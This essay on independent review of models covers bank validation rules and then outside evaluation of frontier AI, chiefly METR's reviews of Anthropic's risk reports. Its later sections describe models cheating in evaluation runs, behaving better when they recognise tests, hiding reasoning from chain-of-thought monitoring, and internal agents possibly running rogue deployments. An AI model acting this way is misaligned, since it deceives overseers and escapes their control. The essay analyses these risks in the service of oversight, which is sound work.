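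The newest rules are guidelines that Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risk with clear accountabilities, but lets firms adapt their methods to their risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms are also accountable for AI that others develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

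MAS published its observations from a review of banks' practices in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). It considered it good practice to require independent validation or review of higher-risk AI before deployment, according to Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the draft of MAS's new guidelines also includes independent reviews before deployment. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the start date for the requirements on oversight and risk systems, and October 2028 for those on controls over an AI system's life cycle.

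### How a bank arranges it

A bank has to start with an inventory, because its validation team needs to know which models exist. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted one party to keep an inventory for the whole firm, even if each department kept its own. It was to include each model's purpose, restrictions, inputs from other models, the people responsible for validation, and the dates of past and planned reviews. The PRA adds outstanding remedial work and a comparison of intended with actual use. A department that wants to avoid a three-month review has a reason to call its model a spreadsheet. OSFI expects institutions to survey their staff periodically for new models.

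The inventory also records each model's tier. The owner has a similar reason to propose a low tier, so the PRA wants an independent reassessment of it during validation. Tiers make a permanent team affordable. Suppose a bank has 200 models, of which 20 need twelve weeks of a validator's time each year, 60 need four weeks and 120 need one week. That is 600 weeks of work, or about 14 validators if each works 44 weeks a year. If every model received the twelve-week review, the bank would need about 55 validators.

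The validator only recommends and a committee decides, so that a validator doesn't have to defend their own approval of the default model at the next revalidation. But if the head of lending chairs the committee and lending staff hold most of the votes, the validators have little influence, however good their report. The PRA makes whoever approves a model responsible for ensuring that the bank acts on the validators' recommendations for repairing it. It would also help to minute the committee's reasons whenever it overrules a validator, so that directors and auditors can read them later.

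The head of validation commonly reports to the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of controlling the bank's risks. In the invented bank, this means that nobody in personal lending decides a validator's pay or promotion. If the chief risk officer also runs the team that built the model, the arrangement protects validators much less, because the same executive may have promised the board a launch date. The bank can put the two teams under different managers below the chief risk officer, but the chief risk officer still has the conflict. Moving the development team under another executive removes the conflict but separates the developers from other risk specialists.

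The PRA also wants a named senior manager to take overall responsibility for model risk, including independent validation and effective challenge. The manager should be the most senior person responsible for the risks that the firm's models create. Naming one person makes it harder for the committee, the owner and the validator to blame one another after a failure. Owners and developers remain responsible for following the bank's rules for building and using models.

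Internal auditors then examine the validators. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted auditors to review outside validators' work as rigorously as that of employees. In the UAE, auditors must comment on how independent the validation process is. The CBUAE lets them use experts for technical matters, but the auditors alone are responsible for the conclusions. Auditors could test independence by comparing draft validation reports with the final versions. If a finding about the self-employed fell from "high" to "low" severity after a meeting with the head of lending, the auditor should ask what new evidence came up.

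### The shared employer

Critics of internal validation object that validators and developers still share an employer, a culture and often a bonus pool. The bonus pool is probably the smallest of these problems for an ordinary model. Suppose the default model would add $4 million to the bank's annual profit, and the bank pays 5% of its profit in bonuses. Approval then adds $200,000 to the pool, and a validator who receives one two-thousandth of it gains $100. If the validator instead belonged to a lending division whose 50 people split the $200,000 equally, the gain would be $4,000. Separating validators from the business therefore removes most of the financial temptation in this case.

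It works less well for a model that affects the whole bank. If a capital model raised profit by $400 million, the same validator's share of the bank-wide pool would be $10,000. A bank could pay validators from a fixed budget instead, but they would still own shares, hope for promotion and want their employer to do well.

The firm's culture can weaken a validation team's independence, and this is hard to fix. A validator may want a developer's job next year, or may have learned that executives remember who delayed a launch. Validators and developers may also have had the same training and use the same software, so they unintentionally overlook the same faults. Separate reporting lines don't prevent this. Access to the board and regular audits help validators resist pressure from managers, but the auditors work for the same firm.

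How much this matters depends on who is harmed by a fault, because an internal team can be independent of one department's interests much more easily than of the whole firm's. The default model's error on self-employed borrowers leaves the bank $250,000 short. The bank as a whole wants to know about it, even if the lending department does not, and a team outside that department is well placed to report it. But when a capital model understates risk, the bank can benefit for years while depositors or the public bear part of the danger. When a model wrongly refuses people who would have repaid, the bank loses some business but may never learn of the error, and the applicants bear much of the harm.

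### Firms too small for two teams

Small firms object that they cannot staff two expert teams. Consider a bank with eight models, where two need twelve weeks of review each per year, two need four weeks each and four need one week each. That is 36 weeks of work, less than a full-time job. But the models may include credit scoring, fraud detection and interest-rate risk, and few people can criticise all of them at the level of the specialists who built them. The bank would also have no validator if that one person resigned. Two developers could review each other's models, but each would have a reason to be lenient.

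Supervisors make some allowance for small institutions and subsidiaries. The FDIC did not expect its version of the Federal Reserve and OCC guidance to apply to institutions with under $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. The PRA lets a subsidiary rely on its parent's validation of a model if the parent meets the PRA's standards, the data and assumptions suit the subsidiary, and the review was rigorous enough for the model's importance to the subsidiary. The last condition is necessary because a mortgage model that is minor for an international group may determine most of the lending at one of its small banks.

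The Canadian and UAE rules allow a small bank without a parent to hire outside validators. The 2011 American guidance required a designated person inside the bank who could understand and evaluate the outsiders' work, check that they had covered the agreed scope and follow up the problems they found. That person needs less time than a full validator but much of the same expertise. A bank that hires a consultant because it employs no such expert therefore has nobody who can judge the consultant's report.

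## The case for judging a review by its rigour, not by who does it

A bank can meet most definitions of independent review by hiring a consultant, even if the consultant's report is poor and the bank cannot judge it. A developer from the mortgage team who spends a month trying to break the default model may find more problems than a validator who has a separate manager but only two days. People who start from such cases see independence as a means of getting good criticism. They want boards and supervisors to ask how thorough a review was and whether the model changed, and to let the bank choose the reviewer.

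American bank supervisors adopted much of this view in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC wrote in SR 26-2 that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". This extended the 2011 guidance, under which banks already had to judge independence by actions and outcomes.

### How a fixed structure can weaken reviews

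An examiner can check a reporting line in five minutes by looking at an organisation chart. Checking whether a review was rigorous requires reading the validator's code and repeating some of the tests. An examiner with hundreds of models to cover will tend to check the chart, and banks will learn to spend money on whatever examiners check. Their reviews may then produce tidy reports with the right signatures but lead to few changes in the models.

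Shaun Harms, a regulatory consultant, described something similar at community banks in *OCC Actions on Community Bank Supervision Offer a Moment for Risk Reflections*, an article from the industry association ProSight. Harms said that until the autumn of 2025, examiners were "in a box, going through the checklist". That October, the OCC told community banks (those with up to $30 billion in assets) that they could fit the nature and frequency of validation to their risks. But the head of model risk at one community bank told ProSight that this changed nothing about how examiners had treated the bank, so the checklist habit was probably not universal.

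Blanket rules also use up validators' time. The invented bank with 200 models spends 120 of its 600 weeks of validation a year on 120 low-risk models. If it stopped those reviews and gave the time to its 20 most important models, each would get 18 weeks instead of 12. That is probably better if the models are in the right risk tiers, but any of the 120 that belongs in a higher tier would get no independent review. The bank may also use the saving to employ nearly three fewer validators, in which case the important models get no extra time.

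A slow review costs money even when it finds no faults. Suppose a new fraud model would prevent $50,000 of losses a month, but has a one-in-ten chance of containing a fault that would cost $1 million. A review that is certain to catch the fault is worth $100,000 on average. That is more than the $50,000 the bank would lose by waiting one month for the review, but less than the $450,000 it would lose by waiting nine. If the fault would cost $10 million, the review would be worth $1 million, and even a nine-month wait would be worthwhile. Delay is therefore a good reason to speed up reviews of low-stakes models, but a weak reason to relax reviews of large credit models.

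Heavy rules can also push a bank towards using no model at all. A manager who sets credit limits by instinct faces far lighter requirements than one who uses a simple regression. A writer for GARP, the Global Association of Risk Professionals, called this danger "no-model risk" and argued that a bad model is usually much less dangerous than none. The worry about discouraging models is fair, since nobody validates instinct, but the claim about bad models seems too strong. A bad model can repeat one error across 100,000 applications, and staff may trust it more than a colleague's hunch.

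### What the banks asked for

In October 2025 the banks' trade associations put these arguments to the White House, which had asked which rules were holding back AI. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, called independent review "increasingly burdensome" as models multiply. It wanted regulators to confirm that the lowest-risk models do not necessarily need it before deployment. It also wanted examiners to focus on a model's actual risks rather than on whether a bank had "faithfully recreated each detail of a particular control framework".

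The association complained that examiners might fault a bank's policies even when no model had produced a harmful result, while non-bank lenders would typically face scrutiny only for breaking the law. Its objection to the unequal treatment is reasonable. But the default model's error on self-employed borrowers does no visible harm until they stop paying, so an examiner who waits for a harmful result will be too late to prevent the bank from making those loans.

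The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), another trade association, told the White House that applying the 2011 guidance to newer kinds of AI had delayed approvals by up to nine months, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025). BPI wanted regulators to exempt lower-risk models from "overly burdensome" validation, in PYMNTS's paraphrase, and to consider "the risks of not innovating", because criminals were already using AI against banks. The nine-month figure is a maximum from an interested party. It doesn't show how long a typical approval takes, or how much of the wait comes from validation rather than from other causes, such as a supplier slow to answer questions.

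Bankers disagreed about whether to keep the 2011 guidance. The Consumer Bankers Association still thought it an effective foundation and wanted its principles to cover non-banks as well. BPI had called for outright repeal in April 2025. Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* that senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed with BPI because they wanted consistent supervision. These executives know better than most what validation finds, although many run departments that get part of their budget because of the guidance.

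### What changed in 2026 and what stayed

The agencies gave the industry much of what it had asked for.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | No size limit at first; the FDIC's later version was mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion |
| Meaning of "model" | A quantitative method that applies theory to produce quantitative estimates | Only complex methods of this kind |
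| Effort | Fitted to the bank and its models, with detailed advice on each stage | Guided by materiality, as the bank assesses it |
| Validators | Generally people with no part in development or use | Objective experts with "sufficient independence" |
| Departing from the guidance | No promise about criticism | No supervisory criticism for that reason |

A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still be in scope if it has many models, complex models, or business outside traditional community banking. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) gives the example of a bank that relies heavily on purchased models for credit decisions, deposit pricing or detecting money laundering.

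The new definition of a model classifies methods by technique, regardless of their consequences. It probably excludes a hand-written rule that refuses every applicant with a recent missed payment, even if the rule turns away thousands of people. A complex model used to plan how much cash to stock in a few machines does meet the definition, though the bank can then classify that model as immaterial.

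Materiality determines how much work is done on models within scope. The agencies generally rank models that manage financial risk or help to meet regulatory requirements above others. Charles River Associates reports that many practitioners seem to welcome the chance to concentrate on models behind material decisions. That is sensible when validators' time is scarce. But materiality is measured by the bank's own exposure, so a $2 million lending scheme for recent immigrants may be immaterial to a $30 billion bank even though it is very important to applicants.

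According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies kept effective challenge but gave banks more freedom in how they apply it. Challengers still need "sufficient independence", and the agencies list misaligned incentives between developers and validators among the conflicts of interest a bank should deal with.

A bank therefore can't let developers approve their own work and cite the sentence about structure in its defence. It could plausibly let a mortgage developer review the default model, provided the developer would lose nothing by criticising it. The agencies do not define "sufficient", so a bank has to decide how much independence is enough. A useful test might be whether the reviewer could report that the model needs rebuilding without harming their pay or prospects.

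### Generative AI and the OCC's "super intelligence" framework

The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. The exclusion settled the Consumer Bankers Association's question of whether a chatbot's text counts as a "quantitative estimate" and so makes the chatbot a model, but left open how a bank should validate the chatbot.

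In April 2026 the OCC promised that the agencies would issue a request for information on AI "in the near future". In May, a critic complained in RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) that the agencies had given no timeline. As of early December 2026, they do not seem to have published the request.

The OCC has since gone part of the way on its own with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which it issued on 4 November as a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for all the technology it previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary customer-service chatbots. Since the principles of SR 26-2 already cover older kinds of machine learning, the OCC considers the new framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems. Staff prepared the text with the help of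 AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

One of the framework's sixteen components covers internal audit and independent challenge. The OCC puts it in a group called "Assurance", which is meant to provide evidence that a bank's controls keep working. The OCC also says that high-consequence uses may warrant "more independent validation" and tighter limits on what the system can do alone. In this document, it bases risk on consequences, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it. The simple agent that can start transactions could therefore rank high, although SR 26-2 may not count it as a model.

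Morrison Foerster's reasons to adapt the independence of a review include the system's speed of change, its varying answers, its possible consequences and the bank's reliance on outside suppliers. These reasons can conflict. Suppose an AI agent reschedules the debts of customers in arrears, and its supplier updates it every week. The harm it could do is a reason for making its validation more independent, but a validator who needs three weeks for a review can't finish before the agent changes.

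Independent validators could write the tests and set the pass marks, and the agent's owner could run the tests after each update. The validators could then rerun a sample themselves. The owner would do the routine work without setting the standard. A bank could also cite the pace of change as a reason to skip independent review, and the OCC's summary of its principles does not clearly rule that out.

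Newsroom America reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the non-binding framework even to assess themselves, though it still expects their activities to be safe, sound and lawful.

### What an examiner could point to

If structural independence is optional, boards and examiners have to judge rigour directly, and a clean validation report is hard to interpret. Suppose 50 of 100 models have a serious fault. A rigorous validator reports 40 of the 50 and passes 60 models, of which 10 (17%) are faulty. A lenient validator reports 20 and passes 80, of which 30 (38%) are faulty. Their clean reports may look identical. A committee that cannot tell which validator it has must rely on indirect signs, such as whether the validator answers to the developer's boss. A separate reporting line is therefore useful evidence of rigour, even where it does little to improve the review itself.

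A bank can gather direct evidence of a review's rigour, but doing so takes work. It could plant ten known errors in a copy of a model and count how many the reviewer finds. It could also record which models changed after a review and how. The agencies asked for neither in 2026.

Examiners also have fewer documents to cite, because the OCC withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models along with the 2011 guidance. In Risk.net's *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’*, a model risk executive at a bank said after the change that "nobody knows what to do". A critic in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agreed that the old framework suited large language models badly, but objected that the agencies had removed it without replacing it. The critic argued that the losses of 2008 had shown what happens when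 banks rely on complex models without enough independent challenge.

The main reply is that, under a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies can still act on unsafe or unsound practices and breaches of law. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states the promise more narrowly than the guidance does: non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism. The promise also changed less on paper than it seems to have done, because the footnote cites 2021 rules that already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance but let them use guidance to illustrate sound practice.

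The critic in *American Banker* expected examiners to keep asking banks, on grounds of safety and soundness, what their effective challenge is. Patrick Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, made a related point about AI, arguing that examiners have tools they can already use. Examiners had begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cited six people who said regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks.

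Examiners find it harder to turn a question into a criticism that a bank must act on. Suppose a bank with $30 billion in assets let a friend of the developers review the default model, and the friend missed the self-employed segment. The bank has lent these borrowers $10 million and is $250,000 short, which is less than 0.001% of its assets, so an examiner could hardly call the practice unsafe. If it had lent them $4 billion, the same error would leave it $100 million short, and the examiner would have a much better case, although the review was equally bad. A power that depends on the size of the danger gives examiners little to use against poor reviews of small models, or of models whose faults have yet to show. Breaches of law are different, because a bank that gives refused applicants false reasons breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act however small the loans are.

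Some rules on structure also remain. The OCC has separate guidelines for large national banks that prescribe a formal framework with all three lines of defence, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An examiner could cite these if a large bank merged its validators into the development team. The guidelines may not last in that form, because the OCC has proposed changing them and trade groups want them withdrawn, according to FindKnowDo's *Trade Groups Call for Rescission of OCC Heightened Risk Governance Standards*.

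State regulators have been moving towards more detail. They supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

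Federal supervisors now require stronger grounds for criticism of every kind. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus on material financial risks, avoid overemphasizing "check-the-box" procedure and rely more on internal audit when closing issues, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach to Supervision* (2025). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap such policies because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

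Risk managers warned in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) that the United States was substituting auditors for supervisors, and that this could compromise independence. An internal auditor with the skills and time can repeat a validator's tests as well as an examiner can, but works for the same employer as the validator.

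## The case for outside reviewers

A separate reporting line protects a validator from pressure from the lending department, but not from the bank as a whole. This gap matters most when the whole organisation gains from a favourable result. Advocates of outside review conclude that only someone from another organisation can be objective then, and that the public should believe only what an outsider has confirmed.

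Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, fit this description well. Suppose such a company is worth $500 billion, and a finding that its new model is safe to release would raise its value by 2%, or $10 billion. An employee who owns one hundred-thousandth of the company would gain $100,000, compared with the $100 that the validator of the invented bank's default model stood to gain. Moving the employee to another department would not change that gain. The people the model might harm are mostly members of the public who cannot see the evidence.

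A developer's reassuring report on its own model gives the public little evidence that the model is sound, since careful and careless developers alike would publish one. An outside reviewer's confirmation is stronger evidence, but only if the reviewer would have found a serious problem and been free to report it. The value of an outside review therefore depends heavily on what the developer lets the reviewer see and publish.

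### Proposals and legal requirements

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors check companies' claims about safety and security, using information that the companies do not publish. The audits would cover the whole organisation as well as its models, because a well-tested model can still do harm if, for example, someone steals it. The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

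Grades help readers distinguish weak audits from strong ones. Suppose a company states that it never trained its model to hide its reasoning. One auditor asks the company to confirm this in writing. Another interviews engineers who have not seen the written answer. A third inspects the training records and checks that nobody has altered them. All three might report finding no problem, but a dishonest company could easily fool the first auditor and would struggle to fool the third. If the company says only that "an independent party reviewed our model", readers can't tell which kind of audit took place.

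The proposal also deals with the risks of having the audited company pay its auditor, an arrangement researchers have tested experimentally in other industries.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, commits signatories to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to testing it themselves. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

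The second exemption is understandable, since there may be no qualified evaluators to hire. But it weakens the commitment most where outside expertise is scarce, and the company decides who is qualified. The EU's AI Office learns more than the public does, because signatories must also give it any reports from the outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or explain why there are none.

American states have mostly asked for disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they can comply by disclosing that they used none. New York's legislators removed a requirement for an annual independent audit from the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI bill, before passing it in 2025. Neither law, as enacted that year, required an outside audit. New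 York City already required one for some hiring software.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Much of the public evidence on how outside review works at these companies comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It has worked most closely with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted draft, a critique by its internal stress-testing team, and samples of its test data. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions in writing, such as that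 nobody had trained the model to conceal a capability.

METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers over its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time of publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on a company of that size.

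METR's written questions to Anthropic were more useful. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and this "chain of thought" can reveal bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may keep reasoning that way but stop writing it down. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR did not find the error itself, but Anthropic might never have looked again without the question.

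METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over reasoning that Opus 4 might not write down. METR thought the model could be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctively", and that Anthropic's tests might not detect it. METR still considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more of the original ones than the difference suggests. METR could not directly verify some of the figures it relied on, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into training Opus 4 than earlier models.

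The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, appeared in March 2026 and covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the unredacted report, including five passages that the public version omits, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Its main worry this time was evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. METR had also seen the model misbehave in ways that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring the models' abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which its predecessor did, though METR had not set up or checked the two models' runs identically. It marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

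Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review, and METR withdrew two significant and six minor issues. METR published its reviews of both versions and told readers to prefer its review of the original. This is good practice because a reader who saw only the second review would think Anthropic had made a better case from the start.

METR dropped or downgraded other objections because of information Anthropic gave it privately. For example, Anthropic had used software to scan its training exercises for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the exercises and that people had done a basic check of those. METR found this fairly reassuring, but its readers could not examine the check. Anthropic also privately admitted to flaws in an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out harmful side tasks, and said the model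 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about uncaught mistakes in the other experiments.

METR also wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release doesn't have that evidence.

### A conclusion without enough support

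Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development, including research on AI itself. A model able to do such research could help build more capable models faster than anyone can make them safe. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of the relevant tests for them to set an upper limit on its abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

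METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized the survey in May 2026. The lowest answer an employee could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same unanimous result as sixteen who each put it at 0.1%. The survey also told staff at the start that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

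Five of the 16 participants gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, but apparently not the eleven who had given the lower, more reassuring answer. Such one-sided follow-up can only reduce the number of higher answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly gave the lower answer, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

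METR judged that this section of Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. A bank's validator might likewise accept a credit model's score while rejecting the developers' evidence for it. Unlike METR, which could only publish its opinion, the validator could make approval conditional on better evidence.

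METR wrote a second version of the review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the count, and left out one significant and one minor issue. METR said it expected the public report to change accordingly. A later copy of METR's summary (METR, 2026) no longer includes that expectation, but this does not show whether Anthropic made the correction.

### Who decides what the public sees

METR's other work in 2026 was more an investigation of its own than a check on a company's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments"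 (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The summary records minor edits after the companies' comments but no changes to the companies' practices.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out a lighter review based only on the company's internal report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR saw scores for unreleased models, figures on staff and computing power, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

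The companies' power over these publications varied, and so did their use of it:

| METR's review | Company's power over publication | What changed as a result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Checked the text under a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Could redact or veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
| May 2026, automated research | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
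| May 2026, four companies | Could redact their own non-public information or leave silently, but not veto the report | Some supporting details removed |
| October 2026, misalignment | Could redact or veto | Minor clarifications, no redactions |
| November 2026, research acceleration | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

To its credit, Anthropic does not seem to have used its vetoes, and it let METR publish the unflattering review in May. But a veto can influence a review even if it is never used, because a reviewer who knows about it may soften the wording in advance. Readers also can't tell how many reviews a company has blocked, if any.

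The four-company report raises a similar problem because companies could withdraw without the public knowing. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, and three leave after seeing embarrassing results. The public then reads about seven companies without embarrassing results and never learns that three others took part. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but the terms would have allowed it.

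METR openly described its own restraint in that report. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part, but it means that a company that runs its models more safely than the others gets little public credit.

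Outside evaluators got better terms in the autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also noted that it had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

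*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the terms, quotes Anthropic's statement that it cannot veto what METR publishes. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. This improves on the spring terms because readers can at least learn that the reviewer objects.

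### The November assessment

The research acceleration assessment was METR's deepest look inside a company, and it shows how little of what a reviewer sees may reach the public. METR started work in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms, and describes a much broader right to redact than those terms allow. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but could not reveal the redacted material.

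Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

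A reader with only these numbers might settle on 1.4, or on no figure at all. METR settled on about 2, partly because of evidence it cannot share. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite these limits. It seems reasonable to trust a competent witness in this way, but other scientists can't check how METR got from the public numbers to its conclusion.

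METR made a more specific finding with its access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Publicly, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

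The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but many readers would have assumed a figure of about 1.5. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out, and an Anthropic employee would have had to contradict the company in public to do so.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check.

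### Objections to relying on outsiders

The most basic objection to voluntary outside review is that the company can end it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison fails on this point because a bank cannot remove its government examiners.

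Revocable access is still better than none, because a company that expelled its reviewers after an unwelcome finding would attract attention, which gives it some reason not to. This deterrent is probably weakest when the company expects a very damaging report, since it may prefer a week of bad headlines about access. A contract with a fixed term and a public notice of termination would help a little.

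Gyges also doubts that METR is independent, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Accountants would generally have to withdraw from an audit of people they had lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw under such rules. Anthropic did not pay METR for the November assessment, but gave it free tokens to use Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Losing one company's tokens would therefore harm METR's work less than losing access, without which it could not do this kind of review.

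These ties weaken the claim that outsiders are objective simply because they work elsewhere. They don't prove bias, though, and METR's criticisms of the survey were blunt. Few people are experts on frontier models, and many of them have worked together, so barring everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave nobody competent to do the work.

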